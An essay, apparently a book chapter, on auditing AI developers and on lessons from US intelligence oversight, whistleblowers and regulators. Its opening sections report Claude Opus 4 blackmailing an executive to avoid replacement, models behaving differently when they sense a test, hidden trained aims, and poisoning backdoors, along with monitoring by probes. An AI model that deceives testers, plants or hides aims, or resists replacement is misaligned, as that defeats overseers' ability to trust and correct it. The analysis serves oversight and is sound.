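Full access to a company doesn't guarantee that auditors will understand its model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an aim deliberately trained into a model. One group trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would reward, even where users wouldn't want it. Four other teams, who didn't know this aim, then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using a mixture of conversation, analysis of the model's inner workings and searches of its training data. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed.

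One team's failure is weak evidence about the value of access, but it is unsurprising, because the training data contained traces of how the researchers had built the aim into the model. The test was also easier than a real audit in one respect, since the teams knew there was something to find. A real auditor who finds nothing has to decide when to stop looking.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't show that a model has no hidden aim, because a model that hides an aim whenever somebody tests it will give answers that look the same as those of a model without one. Such tests can still show that a model has some ability, or measure its bias. Yet laws increasingly presume evidence that a model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu compared seven laws and policies from around the world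 with the access that independent evaluators normally have. In all seven cases, that access fell short of what the law or policy seemed to assume.

California's SB 53 ranked among the worst for independent audits. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside safety assessments and allowed civil penalties, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 instead requires companies to disclose information and report incidents, but not to have their claims about catastrophic risk independently assessed.

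There is good evidence that models sometimes behave differently in tests. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 played an office assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and had the means to blackmail the executive responsible. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. These figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, but the pattern resembles that of Volkswagen's software, which cleaned the exhaust when it detected a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still treats awareness of testing as a limit on the company's own measurements.

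How much this weakens a test depends on how often the model recognises it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a test would expose the aim 80% of the time if the model behaved as usual. If the model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate to about 2%. If it recognises the test half the time and behaves well when it does, a pass lowers the estimate to about 6%. If it always does so, the estimate stays at 10%. Seth and Sankarapu's "cannot" is strictly right only in the last case, but nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows which case applies.

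One way around this is to look inside the model. A linear probe is a simple program that learns which patterns in a model's internal computations go with, say, lying. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, however, about nine in ten flagged answers would be honest. An auditor could still use the flags to decide which answers to read. Researchers also had to create the deceptive answers used to train the probes, and a model's own deception might look different. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods can't yet settle the question alone, but they want evaluators to have access to models' internals so that they can try.

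### Checking the training itself

Many of the public's suspicions concern what the developer did, and an auditor can often investigate that without working out what the model is thinking. To find out what a developer rewarded in training, the auditor can read the instructions given to the people and models that grade answers, run the code that calculates the reward, and compare highly scored answers with poorly scored ones. An auditor doing this at OpenAI in April 2025 could have seen the new reward for thumbs-up ratings before users noticed the flattery. It would have been harder to tell whether the company wanted a more ingratiating product, since the code would be the same either way. For that, the auditor would have had to read internal messages and conduct interviews.

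A secret behaviour is much harder to find in the records, because it may take very little data to train. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 documents planted in its training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The number hardly changed with model size, though the largest model they tested was small by commercial standards. Teaching a model to subtly favour its maker would presumably take more, but an auditor searching billions of documents could easily miss a few thousand.

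The auditor must also know that the records are complete and true. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check this in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and declares which data it used between them. The auditor picks an interval, repeats the training with the declared data and compares the results. If the developer used undeclared data in that interval, the results should differ by more than the small variations that computers introduce. Repeating a randomly chosen 1% of a training run would cost roughly 1% of the original computing bill, which a large developer could afford. But a check of that size would probably miss undeclared data used in only a few intervals.

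Attested computation would reduce the need to repeat the work. Some chips can calculate a hash of the program and data they are running and sign it with a key the manufacturer built in. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer could then confirm that a particular filter had processed a particular dataset and that the training program had read the filtered version. A developer would have to design its systems for this from the start. Even then, a signature from one training run would not reveal another run on different chips, so the auditor would need to compare the company's total computing use with the runs it had declared. The auditor would also need to check that the released model matches the final copy from the declared run.

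These methods all rely on the developer's own labels. If an earlier fault recorded an opted-out user as willing, that user's chats would end up in training even though the filter worked correctly. An auditor could catch this by opening ordinary accounts without telling the company, opting out, and typing unique nonsense sentences into the chats. Months later, the auditor would search the training data for those sentences. If the fault affected 1% of opted-out accounts, 100 planted accounts would have a 63% chance of revealing it, and 300 would have a 95% chance. The method needs no new technology and costs little, but the auditor must be able to search the real training data, and the developer must not be able to tell which accounts belong to the auditor.

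## Overseers and insiders with access to secrets

An outside auditor needs the developer's permission to search its data, but a government can set up an overseer, a permanent body with a legal right to see what the public cannot. The United States did this for its intelligence agencies in the 1970s, after they had abused their secrecy for decades. These agencies can't publish most of what they do without alerting the people they watch, so the public has to rely on the overseers' judgement. The fifty years since have made it fairly clear what such bodies can do, and how often the public has learned of wrongdoing only because somebody broke the rules to reveal it.

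### The FBI's campaigns against Americans

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO (short for counterintelligence programme), a set of secret operations against Americans whose politics its director, J. Edgar Hoover, considered dangerous. It began with the Communist Party and spread to civil rights leaders, Black nationalists, the Ku Klux Klan and student opponents of the Vietnam War. Besides watching people, agents sent anonymous letters to break up their marriages, tried to get them sacked and provoked quarrels between rival groups. In November 1964 the bureau mailed Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms, with an unsigned letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. Senate investigators later counted more than 2,300 COINTELPRO actions that headquarters had approved.

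Outsiders uncovered the FBI's COINTELPRO programme. On the night of 8 March 1971, a few anti-war activists, whom the FBI never caught, broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole about 1,000 documents and mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. One memo recommended more interviews with activists, to convince them that "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another page carried the unexplained word COINTELPRO. Hoover ended the programme within weeks, though according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO* he said that the bureau would handle future operations case by case. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, sued for documents explaining the word and began receiving them in late 1973.

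### The Church Committee and the bodies that followed

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. On 27 January 1975 the Senate voted to investigate, with the Democrat Frank Church as chairman and the Republican John Tower as his deputy, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. Their panel, known as the Church Committee, could demand documents and question officials under oath. It published 14 volumes of reports in 1975 and 1976, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Church Committee*. Besides COINTELPRO and MKUltra, it exposed CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders. It also found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 private letters and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of telegrams.

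Church worried most about what the agencies might do later. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) quotes him telling a television interviewer in August 1975 that the technology could "make tyranny total in America".

A temporary committee could not provide ongoing oversight, so Congress created permanent overseers. The Senate set up an intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get a warrant from a secret court before wiretapping suspected spies in the United States. That year Congress also created posts in many departments for inspectors general, internal investigators who report to both Congress and the head of their agency. It created an independent inspector general at the CIA in 1989. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it added a privacy board to review counterterrorism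 programmes.

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can stop | What it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Classified briefings, budgets and reports, though only a few leaders hear about some covert operations | Nothing directly, but Congress can cut the money or change the law | Very little, unless they vote to release a secret |
| Surveillance court | The government's applications, and the breaches that the government reports | Any surveillance that needs its approval | Opinions that the government has declassified |
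| Inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Nothing, but they can recommend changes | Unclassified versions of their reports |
| Privacy board | Classified counterterrorism programmes | Nothing, but it can recommend changes | Its reports, once officials have removed the secrets |

Only the court can refuse a particular request, and between 1979 and 2012 it rejected about a dozen applications and approved nearly 34,000. Critics called it a rubber stamp. The judges replied that they often made the government change an application before approving it, and later statistics support their account. In 2017, when the published figures included such changes, the court modified or refused, at least in part, 467 of 1,614 applications, or 29%.

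A judge who hears only the government's side can still be misled about the facts. A court approved all four of the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. He caught the errors because he could read the FBI's files, which the judges had not seen.

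### What the overseers knew before Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the NSA in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The first one published was a court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

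Congress's intelligence committees knew about the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and more than a dozen judges of the surveillance court had approved it repeatedly since 2006. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper answered, and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so.

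An overseer who is not allowed to speak stays silent whether the agency behaves well or badly, so the silence is as weak a reassurance as a denial. A citizen watching that hearing would have been wrong to assume that a senator who knew the truth would object to a lie.

Documents released after Snowden's disclosures showed that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had done more to restrain the NSA than the public could have known. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking incoming phone records against an alert list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had broken the privacy rules so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". For about six months he made the agency ask permission for each search. In 2011 another judge found that the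 NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, ruled its procedures unconstitutional and forced it to change them.

The court did much worse at judging whether the phone programme was legal at all. Its judges had heard only government lawyers. The privacy board concluded in January 2014 that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and had not made a concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation the board examined. In 2015 a federal appeals court, which had heard lawyers for both sides, ruled that the law did not authorise the programme. Congress ended bulk collection that year, left the records with the phone companies and provided for outside lawyers to argue against the government in important secret cases.

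### Transparency reports and the FBI's searches

Google had published counts of government requests for users' data since 2010, and after Snowden's disclosures it and other technology companies wanted to include national security orders. They went to court, and in January 2014 the government agreed to let them publish ranges. The narrowest ranges started at 0–249, so a company that had received no orders and one that had received 200 could report the same range. These reports corrected the impression that the NSA had unlimited access to the companies' servers, but users couldn't learn from them whether anybody had read their email.

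The government's own statistics were more useful. Under a 2008 law known as Section 702, the NSA collects the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to Americans. The FBI can search part of this collection for an American's name or email address if it expects to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

A surveillance court opinion from April 2022, published a year later, described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. FBI staff had looked up people arrested at protests after the police killed George Floyd, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Government lawyers who audit the searches had found the violations and reported them to the court. The FBI then changed its software so that searches no longer included surveillance data by default and staff had to choose to include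 it. It also required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.

FBI searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 119,000 in 2022, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. The drop overstates the effect of the reform, because nearly 2 million of the 2021 searches came from a single investigation into foreign hacking. The figures are also the FBI's own. Still, the decline after 2022 is too large to be an accident, and the changed default probably explains much of it. Defaults have a similar effect on chatbot users who never change their privacy settings.

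### Better conduct, little sign of more trust

Oversight of the intelligence agencies improved their conduct. By one count, the FBI's domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to about 600 in September 1976. Most of the fall came before the Justice Department's new rules took effect that spring, so exposure may have done more than the rules. *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) credits the Church Committee with helping to turn routine illegal surveillance into a supervised exception. The phone programme is a large counterexample, since it was unlawful even though the overseers supervised it. But the agencies mostly reported their breaches to the court and corrected them, which Hoover's FBI is unlikely to have done.

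There is little sign that oversight restored trust. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with a highly favourable opinion of the FBI fell from 84% in 1965 to 52% in 1973 and 37% in 1975. Much of that fall came before the committee's hearings, which gave people more reasons for distrust. In January 2014 President Obama announced limits on the phone programme. Among people who had heard about the limits, 73% told Pew that the changes would not do much to protect privacy. The share with a favourable view of the NSA hardly changed, from 54% in October 2013 to 51% in early 2015.

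Party loyalty has since outweighed any effect of oversight on public trust. In 2022 Gallup found that 79% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the FBI was doing an excellent or good job, although both were rating an agency overseen by the same court and committees.

Oversight is also easier to dismantle than it looks. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the privacy board, leaving one member, too few for the board to issue formal reports. Judge Walton, who had caught the NSA's violations in 2009, ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his decision. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that January without giving Congress the notice the law requires. Someone who trusted the agencies because these people were watching them had good reason to trust them less by February 2025, even if the agencies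 behaved the same.

### Three ways of going public

Peter Buxtun joined the Public Health Service in San Francisco in 1965 to trace the contacts of people with venereal disease, and heard about the Tuskegee study from colleagues. He wrote to his superiors to complain in 1966, and they summoned him to Atlanta, where an official berated him. He wrote again in 1968, and the panel that the CDC convened the next year endorsed the study. By 1972 Buxtun had left the service. He gave his papers to a friend at the Associated Press, and the study ended within months of the AP's story. Six years of internal complaints had not stopped the study because they went to the people responsible for it.

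The Media burglars had no official way to complain. People outside the FBI couldn't object to a programme whose name they didn't know, and in 1971 Congress had no committee devoted to overseeing the bureau's secret work.

The House intelligence committee later criticised Snowden for not approaching the overseers available to him. Those overseers might not have acted, because the committees and the court had already accepted the phone programme. As a contractor, he also had weaker legal protection than a government employee. But he took many documents about spying on foreign governments, which had little to do with Americans' privacy. The United States charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

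Buxtun went through the proper channel and then to the press, without risking prison. A good disclosure law should shorten that process by letting insiders report to someone independent of the people they accuse. Such a law would probably not have helped Snowden much, since he disagreed partly with the overseers themselves.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often insiders matter. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that courts dismissed or that settled for small sums, and read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed each fraud.

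In 64 cases the company's own governance exposed the problem, for instance when new managers announced it. The other 152 came from outside that system, as Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) summarises:

| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 15% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
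| Industry regulators | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | about 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees exposed about 12% of all 216 cases. They led the list, while auditors and the SEC, whose job was to catch fraud, together accounted for less than a fifth of the 152. The count probably understates employees' part, since Dyck and colleagues could not always tell whether a reporter had a secret tip from one. The study also covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show whether employees know about the best-hidden ones and keep quiet.

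Employees had good reasons to keep quiet. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, although they had only a couple of years of data after it passed.

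Financial rewards seem to have worked better. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, and the successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. These claims are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap remained after the study adjusted for industry characteristics.

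### Government testers without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best-known attempt at a government overseer for AI. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release, and has reported dozens of vulnerabilities to developers. But it depends on the companies' goodwill because, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, it has no legal power to demand access to their models.

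In September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the British testers. Anthropic said that only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, so that American systems could be secured first. A senior official explained the request more bluntly: "Because they're American companies." *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request.

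Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models two days before the request became public, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). The White House withdrew the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, which is short for a government agency but long enough for a developer to release a model.

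Anthropic's decision is weak evidence that it had something to hide, because its own government wanted the same thing. Users in Britain still lost a check they might have relied on. Voluntary access can end because of a diplomatic disagreement unrelated to safety, or because a company dislikes the last report, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's oversight of AI, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a release. The government had already proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies based anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Enforcing the clause against a company in San Francisco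 would be difficult if Washington objected.

The American government has more influence over American developers, but the public knows little about how it uses that influence. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to let the government assess new models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*). Officials finished the framework for these tests in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model on them, but without the rules, outsiders can't tell what a pass requires.

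Congress is considering three bills that would replace these requests with legal powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model without a licence |
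| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the intelligence model, because the government's own staff would see inside the companies and a minister could act on what they found. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three.

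Neither the British institute nor these bills deal mainly with promises about data.

### A regulator that can demand answers

Unlike the British institute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has the legal power to order a company to answer detailed questions about its business without first suspecting it of an offence. When it does suspect one, it can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. Among other things, it asked how they make money from keeping people engaged and what they do with personal information from conversations, which outsiders had no other way to find out.

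The FTC can act against "deceptive" practices, which makes a company's published promises enforceable. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it had accused of misleading customers about face recognition and of keeping photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. A developer that trained on chats from users who had opted out could face the same order. Deleting a large commercial model would cost far more than the $2,500 fine California can seek for each violation of its training data law.

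The FTC's authority over training choices is less certain. If a developer publicly promised not to reward its model for prolonging conversations and then did so, the FTC could probably call that deceptive. If the developer had promised nothing, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, which requires evidence of substantial harm. Vague behaviour specifications would therefore give developers legal protection.

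The FTC also has weaknesses as an overseer. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. Its general studies are slow. For example, one on social media companies took from 2020 to 2024. Politics can change its priorities, and in March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners.

### A review panel that the company could close

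In 2016, while working on the Streams kidney app for the Royal Free hospital, DeepMind tried to create its own overseer by inviting a panel of unpaid outsiders to review its health work. Julian Huppert, a former MP, chaired the panel, and its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. DeepMind gave the panel access to its staff, a budget to commission its own checks, and permission to publish. The panel's reports were frank about the company's failings, and in 2018 the panel questioned how far DeepMind Health could stay independent of Google's parent company.

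That November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. The company said the panel had suited a British unit but was unlikely to suit a global one. DeepMind had earlier promised never to link patients' data to Google accounts or services. It said the move did not necessarily break that promise, because the hospitals still controlled the data. The legal scholar Julia Powles called the announcement "trust demolition".

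The panel had real access and used it well, so its end is more instructive than a sham panel's would be. It could not stop the move, and it disappeared when patients most needed somebody to check whether the old promises still held. DeepMind could have avoided the panel's loss by committing to keep it for as long as the unit held patients' records, whichever company owned the unit. METR's access to Anthropic has the same weakness.

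### People inside AI developers

Employees know things that an overseer would have to search for. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose nearly $2 million. After press coverage the company dropped the threat, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for "a right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

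Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned product. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that such a dispute discourages other employees from speaking up, whatever the real reason for the dismissal.

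California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, protects some employees of the largest developers who report dangers to the authorities or to managers. It also requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Late amendments, which Winshell (2025) criticises in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, limited the protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. A danger also qualifies only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, recommends following New York, which protects reports of dangers to public health or safety without such a threshold.

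An engineer who discovered that excluded chats were going into training would meet neither of SB 53's tests for protection. California's older general law might protect her better, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, and breaking a promise to consumers may be illegal. Someone who reports a lie about data is therefore probably better protected than someone who reports a dangerous but lawful training choice.

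The main federal proposal, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would narrow that gap. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Workers would need only a reasonable belief, and could report to a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress, according to AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026). AIWI objects that the bill's wording about an "appropriate response" could limit this protection, because an employer might argue that it had responded appropriately to the danger.

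The bill has been before the Senate since 15 May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. As of August neither version had become law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a separate House draft from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. That might have weakened SB 53 before Congress agreed on a replacement.

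Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation may not be enough, given what Dyck and colleagues found about Sarbanes-Oxley. At the False Claims Act's lowest reward rate of 15%, an employee who stood to lose $2 million in shares would need the government to recover more than $13 million to come out ahead. The FTC pays no rewards and often can't fine a first offence. The False Claims Act might apply if a developer sold its model to a federal agency and lied about how it handled the agency's data.

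Making it easier for employees to speak would also make their silence more informative. Grimes's formula gave a secret shared by 200 people a 0.4% to 21% chance of coming out within five years. If legal protection and rewards made each person ten times as likely to reveal it, the range would be 4% to 86%. The tenfold increase is an invented figure, though not an absurd one. Under those conditions, a user who starts with a 10% suspicion that a developer secretly trains on excluded chats, and hears the company deny it, would lower her estimate to between 1.5% and 9.3% after five years without a disclosure. Under the present rules, her estimate would fall no lower than 7.7%.
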